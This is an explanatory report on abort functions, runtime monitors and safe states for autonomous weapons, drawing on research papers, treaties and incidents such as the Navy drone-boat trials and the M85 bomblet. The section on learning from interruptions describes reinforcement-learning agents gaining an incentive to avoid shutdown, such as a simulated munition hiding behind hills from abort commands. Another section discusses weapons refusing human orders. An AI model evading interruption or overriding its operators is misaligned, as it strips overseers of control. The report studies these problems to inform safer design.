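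### Checks a munition can run on itself

A watchdog timer is a separate counter that the main program has to reset at short intervals, say ten times a second. If the program freezes, the counter runs out and the watchdog disarms the warhead. This catches crashes and endless loops, but not a program that is running normally and has selected a civilian radar as its target. It may also miss a partial failure, in which the part of the program that sends the resets still works but the part that recognizes targets does not.

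The weapon can use the time limit and the boundary to detect that its search has run too long or drifted off course, but not that a target inside the boundary is the wrong one.

A cross-check compares two sources that should agree. A munition can compare its satellite position with one from inertial navigation, which tracks its accelerations and turns without using any outside signal. A sudden gap of a kilometre suggests spoofing or a broken instrument. The munition can also require its camera to show a radar-shaped object where its receiver detects a radar signal. This would expose a decoy that transmits like a radar but looks like a box on a trailer. Suppose each sensor wrongly accepts 10% of lookalikes and wrongly rejects 10% of real radars. If their errors are independent, requiring both to agree lets through only 1% of lookalikes but rejects 19% of real radars.

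*Confidence thresholds.* Aborting an attack when the confidence score falls below a set level helps if an object fits no category well. But neural networks, the learned models behind most recognition software, can give high scores to wrong answers. Yatbaz and colleagues found that confidence scores were worse than chance at predicting a car's missed objects, probably because crowded scenes contain both more misses and more high-scoring objects.

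The munition can also check for unfamiliar inputs by comparing its sensor data with the software's training data. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built a simple version that measures an image's brightness, colour saturation, complexity and edges. It rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images. Such a check can catch fog, glare or a damaged camera. It also rejects some unusual images that the software would have read correctly, and accepts some ordinary ones that the software misreads.

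None of these checks reliably catches a confident misidentification. Suppose a civilian airport's radar stands inside the boundary and resembles the military model in its shape and transmissions. The munition would pass every check and attack the radar, because the program is running, the clock and position are within limits, both sensors indicate the same target type, the score is high and the image resembles thousands of training images.

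### A simple monitor over a complex controller

Engineers can seldom prove that learned software will always behave safely. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes complete verification of realistic systems that use such software as infeasible, and recommends enforcing safety limits while the system runs.

This approach, run-time assurance, usually has three parts. A complex controller does the normal work, a monitor checks whether the system is about to breach a safety limit, and a backup controller takes over if it is. Engineers concentrate their proofs on the monitor and the backup, which are simple enough to verify. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps F-16 fighters from hitting the ground. Its backup controller performs one fixed manoeuvre, rolling the aircraft and then pulling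 up.

The backup can be complex if the system checks the backup's plans in flight. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues proved in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that such checks can replace verifying the backup in advance. In their simulations, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

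This method suits collision avoidance because a short program can compare height and distance with a limit. No similar measurement shows that an object is a lawful target. Dario and colleagues point out that a conventional safety monitor needs a separate way to observe the surroundings, but that complex vision tasks often have no straightforward alternative to a neural network.

Designers can still catch some targeting errors by checking position. If planners load the coordinates of every known hospital and civilian airport, a short verified program can compare the munition's aim point with the list and turn the munition away if the point is at a listed site. This would protect an airport's radar no matter how high the recognition score was. It would not protect a school bus or a clinic too new to be on the list, and a spoofed position could defeat the check.

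The monitor also has to raise an alarm early enough for the weapon to abort. *Progress Probes P²* (2026), a paper on monitoring robots, evaluates a monitor by how soon it detects a failure and by its false alarms. The less agile munition needs five seconds to turn aside, so a correct alarm four seconds before impact is too late.

### Monitors in recent tests

Suppose an army's munitions select 1,000 targets, 20 of them wrong, and a monitor stops 95% of wrong attacks and 5% of right ones. It would stop 19 of the 20 wrong attacks and 49 of the 980 right ones. Most commanders could probably accept that. Recent monitors for machine vision perform much worse in civilian tests.

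Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on software that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. The software made errors on about 20% of 2,212 synthetic images. One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angles were within the software's intended operating conditions, another checked for unfamiliar images, and the third checked for unusual activity inside the software's neural network. Each caught only about a fifth of the errors. Together they caught 48%, but they also rejected 39% of the images the software had read correctly. Dario and colleagues concluded that monitors still reject too much correct output for safety-critical use.

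Yatbaz and colleagues tested monitors meant to detect when a car's software misses objects in data from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The software missed at least one vehicle or person ahead in about 15% of 6,019 recorded moments from 150 drives. When set to catch 95% of these failures, their best monitor also raised false alarms in 76% of the moments without a failure. When set to catch 99%, every version they tried raised false alarms in more than 90% of those moments.

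The table applies these rates to the 1,000 engagements. Military sensors and targets would give different rates, so the table shows only how much the result depends on the monitor's quality.

| Monitor | Wrong attacks stopped, of 20 | Right attacks stopped, of 980 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented example | 19 | 49 |
| Driving monitor set to catch 95% | 19 | 744 |
| Driving monitor set to catch 50% | 10 | 234 |
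| Three runway monitors together | 10 | 382 |

A monitor detects errors better when engineers train it on the particular failure that matters. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) tried to predict when software would miss people in photographs, an error that a munition meant to break off near civilians must also avoid. They measured how often a monitor ranked a random failure as more suspicious than a random success. Guessing would score 50%. Standard detectors of unfamiliar images scored 52–54%, while a monitor trained on the software's own failures reached 93%.

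When that monitor rejected suspicious photographs, at a setting with a 5% false-positive rate, the software found 84.5% of the people in the remaining ones, compared with 64.3% without the monitor. The gain shrank on unfamiliar material. In rain, snow and fog, the share rose only from 66% to 71%. Across six unfamiliar styles, including weather, cartoons and tattoos, the average was 34%. War produces many scenes unlike the training data, so an army should expect its monitors to do worse in the field than in the laboratory.

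### When one fault defeats both systems

A monitor is much less useful if the same problem can cause both it and the targeting software to make errors. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering, the dominant concern of this kind, based on experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, is software faults shared by every identical copy. The established defence is design diversity, which means building the two systems differently enough that they are unlikely to share a fault.

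Suppose a share *c* of wrong attacks has a cause that always defeats the monitor too, and the monitor misses a share *m* of the rest. The total share it misses is then:

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *m*

If *m* is 5% and *c* is 20%, the monitor misses 24% of wrong attacks. In the example, about five of the 20 wrong attacks would go ahead instead of one. Four would go ahead even if the monitor caught every error outside *c*, so reducing *c* matters more than refining the monitor.

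In the runway experiment, Dario and colleagues added heavy random noise to the pictures. The software made errors on 82% of them, and the monitor inside its neural network caught only 6% of those errors because the noise had disrupted the signals that monitor relied on. The separate monitor for unfamiliar images caught all of the errors because it measured the picture directly, but it also rejected every picture the software had read correctly.

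Zimmermann and colleagues used a form of design diversity, since their monitor compares the software's internal signals with those of a separate vision model. They warn that an attacker could craft images to fool both. An enemy has good reason to try this, for example by disguising a military radar so that the munition's monitor rejects it.

Using different software for the targeting system and its monitor does not help if both rely on the same wrong information. If intelligence staff label a civilian weather radar as a military model, and engineers use that label in both programs, both will accept the radar as a target. Similarly, if ten munitions in a swarm run identical software, their agreement on a target is little more reliable than the judgement of one.

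### The pressure to loosen a monitor

Even the hypothetical monitor would look unreliable to its crews, because 49 of the 68 attacks it stops are lawful.

An army might loosen the threshold so that the monitor stops only 1% of right attacks and 80% of wrong ones. In the example, this would allow 39 more lawful attacks and three more wrong ones. Crews would notice the benefit immediately because fewer enemy radars would survive, but they might not learn about the extra wrong attacks for months, or at all if nobody investigates the strikes.

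The pressure increases as targeting improves. If engineers reduce the wrong targets from 20 in 1,000 to two, the original monitor still stops about 50 lawful attacks but prevents only about two wrong ones. The number of lawful attacks stopped for each wrong one prevented rises from fewer than three to 26, although the monitor works as well as before.

The self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 is a civilian example of a system that detected the need to brake but was prevented from doing so. According to a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car's software determined 1.3 seconds before the collision that emergency braking was necessary. Uber had disabled emergency braking while the car was under computer control, to reduce erratic driving. It relied on the safety driver to intervene, but the software was not designed to alert the driver.

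The pressure would be lower if an alarm made the munition circle while an operator examined the target, instead of ending the mission. The operator in the example would have 68 targets to check instead of 1,000, and could let most of the lawful attacks continue. This requires a link to the operator and time to circle. It would do little to stop a wrong attack that the monitor misses, because operators tend to overlook whatever the automation fails to flag. If the driving monitor were set to catch 95% of errors, the operator would have to check 763 targets, which would remove most of the benefit.

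### Arkin's artificial conscience

From 2006, Arkin worked on a self-abort that would apply the laws of war. Just Security's synopsis of Arkin's 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, describes the aim as an "artificial conscience" for military robots. Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a prototype in simulation, with funding from the US Army Research Office. They called its central part an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits.

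The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out. It first checks whether the certainty of the target's identification exceeds a threshold set for the mission. It then tests the attack against stored prohibitions, such as a ban on attacking near cultural property. If the attack violates none, the governor checks whether the rules of engagement, a force's instructions on when to fight, require it. Finally, it searches for the weapon and firing position that would cause the least civilian harm. If any of these steps fails, the governor blocks the attack and reports the reason.

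This order of checks has an advantage over a veto because the weapon holds fire unless the attack passes every test. Arkin's team also addressed the pressure to loosen safeguards by requiring two-key permission to change the stored laws of war.

But the governor depends on the rest of the system for information. It can apply the rule on cultural property only if the system has data showing that such property is nearby. If the system misidentifies the airport's radar as military with high confidence, the governor will apply the rules for military targets to it. Arkin's team openly assumed that machines would eventually identify targets accurately in the confusion of war. Proportionality also requires somebody to express a target's military importance in a form that a program can weigh against deaths. *Ethical Robots*, in Communications of the ACM, reported that it was unclear when, if ever,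 the US Defense Department would use the system.

### Whether a weapon should refuse orders

Arkin's governor checks attacks that the machine proposes. In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, Grimal and Pollard (2021) argue that future machines should also reject mistaken or unlawful orders from people. They argue that the duty to take feasible precautions would require commanders to use a machine that could catch their errors, and to respect its refusals. The machine would keep reassessing the target and the expected civilian harm, and would check for signs that revenge or self-preservation motivated the order. It could reject even a lawful order if it found human error.

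Differences between national rules on obeying orders would complicate the programming. Grimal and Pollard explain that an American soldier may disobey an order only if it is clearly unlawful, whereas German practice requires orders to be compatible with human dignity and useful for the service. Two allies that bought the same munition might therefore need to program it to reject different orders.

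Grimal and Pollard compare their proposal to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which corrects a pilot's mistake. They acknowledge that a malfunctioning anti-stall system led to the grounding of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2019. That system relied on a single sensor, so one false reading could make it override pilots who were flying correctly. Their proposal also assumes future machines with far better judgement than today's. For now, an army could program a munition to reject an order to strike a listed hospital, but it could not rely on the munition to detect that an order was given out of revenge.

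Holland Michel's *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons* argues that fail-safes are already a form of refusal, but that stopping a person from breaking the law is different from enabling that person to comply with it. If a commander orders an unlawful strike and the munition does not carry it out, the outcome is lawful, but the commander has not followed the law.

This objection is a good reason not to treat a machine's refusal as proof of a commander's care. It seems weaker when the commander studies the safeguard, knows its limits and chooses it as one precaution among several, much as a commander might set a time limit. Whether the law accepts this depends on how the dispute between Sari and the ICRC over precautions that a machine takes after launch is resolved.

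*Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) objects to autonomous weapons even assuming they could follow IHL as well as people do, or better. IHL permits force against lawful targets but does not require it, so a soldier remains free to hold fire. The paper cites George Orwell, who decided not to shoot an enemy soldier in the Spanish Civil War partly because the man was running while holding up his trousers. A weapon that attacks whenever the law allows would have fired.

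A self-abort does not answer this objection, because it stops only the attacks it is programmed to stop. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that weapons programmed to show restraint would weaken their case, but they see few signs that states plan to build them. They also concede that a dramatic reduction in suffering could outweigh their argument. Their definition of meaningful human control requires an operator who can intervene during the engagement, so their reasoning supports a human abort even for a weapon that never makes a legal error. The argument is strongest when the weapon targets people and weaker when a munition attacks an unattended radar, because nobody's life then depends on the operator's mercy.

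### Learning from interruptions

Aborts can also change the behaviour of software trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The program receives a numerical reward for good results, and training makes actions that lead to higher rewards more frequent. If an abort ends a practice mission before the reward arrives, and the scoring counts this as a loss, training may favour actions that make aborts rarer, whether or not the program has any wish to survive. For example, a simulated munition might learn to fly low behind hills, where commands seldom reach it.

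*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it receives no reward. This lowers the average reward for an outdoor job to 0.5, which gives the robot an incentive to stay inside even though its owners still consider the outdoor work more important.

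Whether the interruptions have this effect depends on how the program updates its estimate of an action's value. Two common methods use these targets, where *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the next situation, *Q* is the estimated value of an action there and *γ* is a discount on later rewards:

- Q-learning: *r* + *γ* × the highest *Q*(*s*′, *a*) among all available actions *a*
- Sarsa: *r* + *γ* × *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), where *a*′ is the action the program actually takes next

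If an abort forces the munition to turn away, Sarsa includes that turn in its estimate, which lowers the value it assigns to the previous action. Q-learning bases its estimate on the best available action instead of the forced one. Orseau and Armstrong proved that, under certain conditions, Q-learning still converges on the behaviour that would be best if there were no further interruptions. They showed that a simple change gives Sarsa the same property.

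One condition is that the program must keep trying every action in every situation, so early in training an interruption must sometimes have no effect. The chance that an interruption works can only rise gradually towards certainty, which is acceptable in a simulator but not with a live warhead.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) uses a small simulated maze to test whether a program will avoid being interrupted. The program faces a 50% chance of interruption on one route, but it can take a longer path to a button that disables the interruption. Pressing the button earns the highest reward. Q-learning is indifferent to the interruption, but Sarsa and policy-gradient methods, which are widely used today, are not safely interruptible without changes. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the theory to several programs that learn together,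 as the members of a swarm might.

*Enter the Matrix* (2017) proposes feeding an interrupted robot simulated sensor data and rewards, so that the interruption does not affect what it learns. This would be risky in a munition unless a separate controller flew it during the simulation.

A more practical safeguard is to keep the abort function outside the learned software. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends this for AI agents in general, so that an agent cannot tamper with the mechanism. In a munition, a separate receiver could disconnect the warhead's firing circuit whatever the main program was doing. Engineers can also freeze the program before deployment so that the munition cannot learn during its mission. The bias could still return if engineers later retrain the software on recorded missions and count every aborted one as a failure.

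## Whether the stopped weapon is safe

Stopping a weapon protects the people near its target but may endanger others. Once a separate receiver has disconnected the firing circuit, the munition in the running example can no longer attack, but it is still hundreds of metres up with explosive on board, and it has to come down. If it weighs 10 kg and lands at 50 metres per second, it hits with the same energy as a one-tonne car moving at 18 km/h.

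A weapon that self-destructs in the air uses up its explosive but scatters fragments. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) describes an Israeli submunition, a small bomb that a larger shell releases over its target. The M85 contains only 44 grams of explosive but produces about 1,200 fragments, and a loitering munition's warhead is usually much bigger. If the warhead's fragments endangered one hectare, about 50 people would be at risk in a town with 5,000 people per square kilometre, compared with an average of 0.2 on farmland with 20 per square kilometre.

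If the munition fell disarmed instead, it might endanger only ten square metres, a thousandth of the area. Over a town, that is probably safer at first, but it leaves an intact warhead in a street, where a child could pick it up unless somebody guards it. In enemy territory, the other side may recover the explosive, the target profile and the munition's secret keys.

Stopping a defensive weapon exposes the people it protects. Suppose a fault gives a ship's gun a 5% chance, over the next ten minutes, of shooting down a friendly aircraft with two people aboard. Leaving the gun on adds 0.1 expected deaths. Restarting it takes ten minutes, during which a missile could kill 20 people, and a working gun would stop the missile four times in five. If an attack is certain, switching the gun off adds 16 expected deaths. If the chance of an attack is one in 10,000, it adds 0.0016. The two risks are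 equal when the chance of an attack is about one in 160, so the same fault justifies switching the gun off in a quiet port but not during a missile attack. Letting the gun keep tracking targets but fire only with a crew member's approval would often be better than leaving it fully on or switching it off, if the crew had time to approve.

### The US Navy's drone-boat trials

Three incidents off California in 2025 showed that a stopped or supposedly inactive machine can endanger people and vessels nearby. In May, the US Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats when some rejected their inputs and automatically idled, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* says more than a dozen idled. Crews were still towing boats to shore at nine the next morning.

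Idling is a sensible response to instructions the software cannot carry out, but it left the boats in the way of other vessels. A boat drifting in a one-knot current moves more than 18 km in ten hours. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but a follow-up report by four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was corrected and checked immediately.

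In July, another drone boat stalled during a test. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second drone boat rammed its side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters, which obtained video of the collision, described it in *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (Dawn, 2025). Stopping did not protect the first boat from one that was still moving, so when one member of a swarm stops, the others need to receive its position and steer clear.

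The accident on 23 June had a different cause. A support boat was towing a drone boat out of harbour, with the drone boat's engine in neutral and its autonomy mode off. Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled until the boats were* (2026), recounts that the autonomy mode came on and the drone boat lurched forward. Its software required it to stay 80 metres from every other object, which it presumably could not do on a tow line. The drone boat swerved back and forth, capsized the towboat and threw the captain into the water, then turned towards him. A second captain steered his boat between them while a third boat picked the man up.

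Manson writes that an operator on the dock accidentally sent a message disabling the safety lock. In DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, the Navy also blames an "inadvertent command" but does not say whether a person sent it. The programme later added a physical button to block such commands and made the boats display their mode prominently.

These were trials, and according to Manson the programme was not yet ready to put live ammunition on an uncrewed vessel. The evidence is still relevant to armed boats because neither problem involved a warhead. In the June accident, the captain closest to the drone boat had no way to stop it. An emergency switch on the hull would help people in that position, though in wartime an enemy could use it too.

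The operator on the dock took a machine out of its safe state by mistake. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shot down in 2003, the Patriot director did the same. Designers therefore need to make a safe state easy to enter but hard to leave by accident.

### Treaties that require weapons to disarm themselves

For more than a century, governments have regulated weapons that remain dangerous after use. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 covers contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them, and torpedoes. An unanchored mine must become harmless "one hour at most" after the person who laid it stops controlling it. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and torpedoes must "become harmless when they have missed their mark".

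The one-hour limit is an early version of the lost-link rules for drones, since it starts when human control ends. But a mine drifting at two knots still travels 3.7 km in that hour. The convention was also easy to escape, because it applied only if every party to the war had joined it and set no deadline for countries to convert unsuitable mines. The article *1907 Hague Convention VIII* finds that the convention has never strictly applied in any war. The convention does not cover modern influence mines, which explode without contact, for example in response to a ship's magnetic field. The article still concludes that it influenced customary law on sea mines.

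*Amended Protocol II* (1996), which belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, replaced the idea of "harmless" with numbers for anti-personnel mines on land. Its Technical Annex applies to all such mines that aircraft, rockets or artillery deliver from a distance. No more than 10% may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that makes it go dead, so that no more than "one in one thousand" still works as a mine after 120 days. For 1,000 mines, the limits are:

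| Time since the army laid the mines | Most that may still be there | Most that may still work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 30 days | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After 30 days | 100 | 100 |
| After 120 days | 100 | 1 |

If 100 mines fail to self-destruct, the backup has to disable at least 99 of them. More generally, let *s* be the share of mines that fail to self-destruct and *d* the share of those in which the backup also fails. The annex then requires:

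*s* × *d* ≤ 0.001

A self-destruct mechanism that failed only 2% of the time could have a backup that failed 5% of the time. A battery that runs down makes a good backup because a broken timer, which could prevent self-destruction, would not normally stop the battery from draining.

However, up to 100 mines may still contain explosive after 120 days, and a clearance team has to treat all of them as live because it cannot easily tell the one that works from the 99 that do not. The protocol also requires armies to record the estimated location of these minefields, the number of mines and the self-destruction period. If a mine deactivates itself, any device that makes it explode when tampered with must stop working too. That rule would be worth copying for loitering munitions, since an explosive anti-tamper device that outlasted the warhead's fuze would defeat the purpose of disarming it.

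The numerical limits have exceptions. Mines that soldiers lay by hand need not meet them if the army fences, marks and guards the area and clears the mines before leaving. Anti-vehicle mines delivered from a distance need a self-destruction or self-neutralization mechanism and a backup only "to the extent feasible". The limits also apply to how manufacturers design and build the mines, so a batch that performed worse in the field would not necessarily show that anybody had broken the rule.

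The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions treats self-destruction as insufficient on its own. It bans most weapons that scatter explosive submunitions, but Article 2(2)(c) excludes those that meet all of these conditions:

- the munition contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each submunition weighs more than 4 kg;
- each is designed to detect and engage "a single target object";
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism;
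- each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

With fewer submunitions, an attack can leave fewer duds (munitions that fail to explode), and a submunition over 4 kg is easier to find than one the size of a torch battery. The third condition favours submunitions that find their own targets. By including it in 2008, governments accepted a limited form of autonomy as part of making a weapon less dangerous to civilians, but only together with the other four safeguards.

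### The M85 in Lebanon

The M85 bomblet was the main test of whether self-destruction could have been enough. Israel Military Industries developed it to reduce the high failure rates of older American submunitions. It has an impact fuze and a self-destruct mechanism that should explode it if the fuze fails. Most sources claimed a failure rate below 1%, and British commanders who used the M85 in Iraq in 2003 assumed 0.74%.

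After Israel fired M85 bomblets into southern Lebanon in 2006, King and colleagues examined six strike sites in detail. At four of them, a clearance team searched on and below the surface. Three sites had enough evidence for firm failure rates of at least 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2%. A shell carries 49 bomblets, so a 10% failure rate leaves about five duds per shell, compared with one dud for every two shells at 1%. At Blida, a bomb disposal team removed 26 M85 duds in two days.

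The sample was biased towards high failure rates, because nobody would have reported a site where every bomblet exploded. But this bias is unlikely to explain a tenfold gap. If the true rate were 1% and bomblets failed independently, only about one shell in 7,600 would leave five or more duds. King and colleagues also excluded shells that had hit the ground without opening properly, which lowered their figures. They expected worse results in many other wars, because here the ammunition was fairly new, professional soldiers had fired it, and much of the ground was hard.

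Bomblets often failed because one problem disabled both the impact fuze and the self-destruct mechanism. The M85 uses the spin of the shell to arm itself, and excessive spin can break its parts. Bomblets can also damage each other as they leave the shell. If the damage stops the arming sequence early, neither mechanism can work. Other duds had armed fully, and King and colleagues suspected that a faulty explosive component had disabled both mechanisms. Tests could easily miss such common-cause failures because they usually took place on hard ground, where the impact fuze worked well and the self-destruct mechanism was rarely needed.

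The M85 still failed less often than the older American types used in Lebanon. Its better design, age, storage or manufacture may explain some of the difference, so it is unclear how much the self-destruct mechanism contributed.

King and colleagues also rejected the manufacturers' distinction between hazardous and non-hazardous duds. Some sources gave the M85 a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06%, which excluded duds that had not armed. But sensitivity tests found that forces equivalent to rough handling or transport could arm these duds and then set them off. "Disarmed" should therefore mean that ordinary handling cannot rearm the munition, not just that its fuze is in the safe position when it lands.

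### Departures from these treaties

Some governments now say newer cluster munitions have overcome these problems. In early 2026, Norwegian People's Aid's *Study of the contemporary types of cluster munitions with self-destruct mechanisms* invited researchers to test that claim. The organization, which clears mines and helped to produce the M85 study, noted reports that the Pentagon had bought cluster munitions with a claimed failure rate below 1%. No independent public analysis had shown how the newer self-destruct mechanisms performed in real conditions.

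Norwegian People's Aid's *Landmines* (2026) reports that the resulting study, presented in September, found no clear evidence that technology had solved the basic humanitarian problems. Norwegian People's Aid campaigns for the ban, so governments may want other evidence, most usefully failure counts from actual strikes. When it re-released the M85 study, the organization also warned that complex self-destruct mechanisms can make duds less predictable for clearance teams, though it does not suggest that simpler ones would be reliable enough.

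Lithuania gave notice in September 2024 that it was leaving the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and left in 2025. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that the convention still has 124 members and that cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025. Humanity & Inclusion's *2026 Monitor Warns of Growing Threats to Cluster Munition Ban* (2026) reports that 87% of the reported casualties were civilians and lists Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine as users. The casualties include both people hit during attacks and people who later found duds, so the total does not measure how often self-destruction failed.

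Some states are also returning to anti-personnel mines. In January 2026, Finland left the Mine Ban Treaty, which prohibits them. Norwegian People's Aid reports that by October Finland was planning to acquire one million. As long as Finland remains a party to *Amended Protocol II*, any it uses outside fenced and guarded areas must meet the limits in the Technical Annex. If Finland laid all one million outside such areas and they met only the minimum standard, up to 100,000 could remain in the ground after 120 days, with up to 1,000 still working. Lebanon, by contrast, has joined the Mine Ban Treaty despite continuing conflict.

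### How far the comparison holds for a weapon that searches

All these treaties deal mainly with what a weapon leaves behind, so the comparison is useful for failed or unfinished attacks but of little use for preventing wrong ones.

The comparison with older weapons is closest when an autonomous munition misses its target or lands without exploding. The 1907 rule that torpedoes must become harmless after missing their target covers almost the same problem. Experience with the M85 submunition suggests why a self-destruct mechanism should not rely entirely on the parts that make the munition attack. If one battery powers the fuze, the computer and the self-destruct timer, a loose connector could disable all three. The loss of power might still make the munition safer, provided the warhead has no mechanical fuze that works without it.

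The difference in numbers may be smaller than it first appears. Estimates based on Israeli media reports put the submunitions fired into southern Lebanon at about four million, so even a 1% failure rate would have left 40,000 duds. No army fires radar-hunting munitions on that scale. But if half of the nearly two million drones Ukraine built in 2024 had carried warheads and a tenth of those had come down unexploded, they would have left almost 100,000 duds.

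Searching weapons also leave duds over a wider area. The bomblets from an M85 shell usually land within a circle of 100 metres' radius, or about three hectares. The munition in the example could come down anywhere in 40,000 hectares, roughly 13,000 times as much ground. But unlike a mine, it tracks its approximate position, can transmit it if its radio works, and may be able to fly to a safer place before stopping.

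The time limits for mines do not carry over directly to loitering munitions. A mine's long working life explains its 30-day limit, which is 480 times as long as the example's 90-minute search. A loitering munition has no military reason to stay armed for a month after it lands, so it should probably disarm within minutes or hours, with passive deactivation soon afterwards. Its ability to move also helps in choosing where it lands.

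### Choosing a safe state

The CCW's December 2025 draft would have let states use any of several self-disarming mechanisms, but no single mechanism is suitable everywhere. The choices in the table depend on who is near the weapon when it stops and who is likely to reach it first.

| Weapon and setting | Preferred safe state | If that fails | Remaining danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ground robot | Move off the road, lock the weapon and report its position | Stop where it is and go dead | Capture or a blocked road |
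| Drone boat | Lock the weapon but keep lights, steering and collision avoidance working | Anchor or drift with a beacon | Collisions |
| Torpedo or drifting mine | Disarm and sink | Go dead when the battery runs out | Explosive on the seabed |
| Flying munition over empty land or sea | Fly to a cleared point and self-destruct | Self-destruct where it is | Fragments or a dud |
| Flying munition over a populated area | Disarm, leave the area and land at a guarded point | Come down disarmed in the emptiest place within reach | Impact and an intact warhead |
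| Defensive gun under attack | Keep tracking but fire only with the crew's approval | Continue automatically in a narrow, cleared sector | Missed missiles or a wrong engagement |

A ground robot that stops is usually less dangerous than an aircraft that stops, because it does not fall on anyone. But it may block an ambulance or leave its weapon beside a school. Reporting its position helps friendly troops recover it, though an enemy who intercepts the signal may get there first. If capture is likely, the robot can erase its keys and target profile without destroying itself. Self-destruction is harder to justify, because it could harm local civilians whom enemy soldiers have brought to help move the robot.

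At sea, a complete shutdown is often the wrong choice. The drone boats that idled in May were no longer moving under their own power, but other crews still had to avoid them and tow them away. A design that cuts the weapon's power separately would let the boat hold its position and steer around traffic. If the fault is in the steering, as it may have been on an erratic boat, the engine has to stop too. The boat then needs lights and a beacon on a separate battery, and somebody has to collect it.

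A flying munition has the least time, because it cannot simply stop. At 100 km/h, it needs three minutes to reach a disposal point 5 km away, so planners have to choose disposal points before launch and leave it enough power to reach one. A munition that has lost satellite navigation may not be able to find the point. If it is over open country, it may then be best for it to destroy itself at once. Over a town, the area calculation favours disarming it and letting it fall, unless the warhead is likely to explode on impact anyway. A parachute would reduce the force of the landing but might carry the munition into a crowded street.

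In some situations, a weapon has no acceptable safe state. If any engine failure would drop a munition on an inhabited district, planners should count that harm when deciding whether to send it. Moving its route a few kilometres may protect more people than adding a second self-destruct timer.

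## How reliable an abort function must be, and how that can be shown

No treaty sets a failure limit for abort functions like the one that Amended Protocol II sets for scattered landmines. Bruun, Bo and Goussac write in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2023) that the general rules of IHL contain no maximum "fail rate" for weapons and no threshold for how accurately a weapon must recognize its targets. Their study draws on governments' submissions and a workshop with 27 legal experts in Stockholm. The expert group's 2026 draft would have required reliability without giving a figure, but its final report dropped the requirement.

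### When unreliability makes an attack unlawful

A poor abort function will rarely make a weapon unlawful in itself, because the target profile, the boundary and the timer also direct the weapon and limit its effects. It could if the weapon had no timer or boundary and the abort command were the only way to end the search.

Participants in the Stockholm workshop broadly agreed that a "predictably unpredictable" weapon, such as one that attacks everything that moves, would be unlawful. They disagreed about weapons that keep learning during use. Some thought nobody could assess such a weapon after testing, while a few thought learning might make it more reliable if engineers tested that capability first. The first view is stronger for abort functions, because test results apply to the version tested, and the munition may be running a different version by the time an operator needs to stop it.

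Several participants thought that the ban on using weapons indiscriminately is more important here than the ban on indiscriminate weapons. On that view, a known defect matters mainly because it changes what a commander must do before an attack. In an earlier example, the expected number of civilian deaths per launch was two without a link and 0.4 with an operator who could prevent 80% of the strikes that would kill civilians. Suppose the army's own tests show that only half of abort commands get through jamming. The operator then prevents only 40% of those strikes, so the expected number of deaths rises to 1.2. A commander who knows this must use 1.2 rather than 0.4 when weighing civilian harm, and has more reason to shorten the search or choose another weapon.

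The commander can do this only if somebody passes on the test results. Bruun and colleagues report that workshop participants listed six things a user should know, including the risk of malfunction and misidentification, and how and when the user can intervene. Several participants thought it unrealistic to expect users to understand the programming in depth. A short table of abort failure rates in different conditions would probably be enough.

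### The rockets fired at Zagreb

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered a very inaccurate weapon in the case of Milan Martić, president of a breakaway Serb republic in Croatia. On 2 and 3 May 1995, his forces fired M-87 Orkan rockets at Zagreb, killing seven people and injuring 214. In 2007, the tribunal convicted him of ordering the attacks and of other crimes, and gave him a single sentence of 35 years in prison.

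The Orkan is an unguided rocket. Each one carried 288 bomblets, which it released at a height of 800 to 1,000 metres and scattered over about two hectares. His forces fired from close to the maximum range of 50 km, where a rocket could miss by about 1,000 metres in any direction and so land anywhere in a circle of about 314 hectares. If the bomblets were equally likely to fall anywhere in that circle, about one rocket in 157 would cover a particular building. Real misses tend to cluster around the aim point, so the odds were probably somewhat better, but still too low to target a single building in a city.

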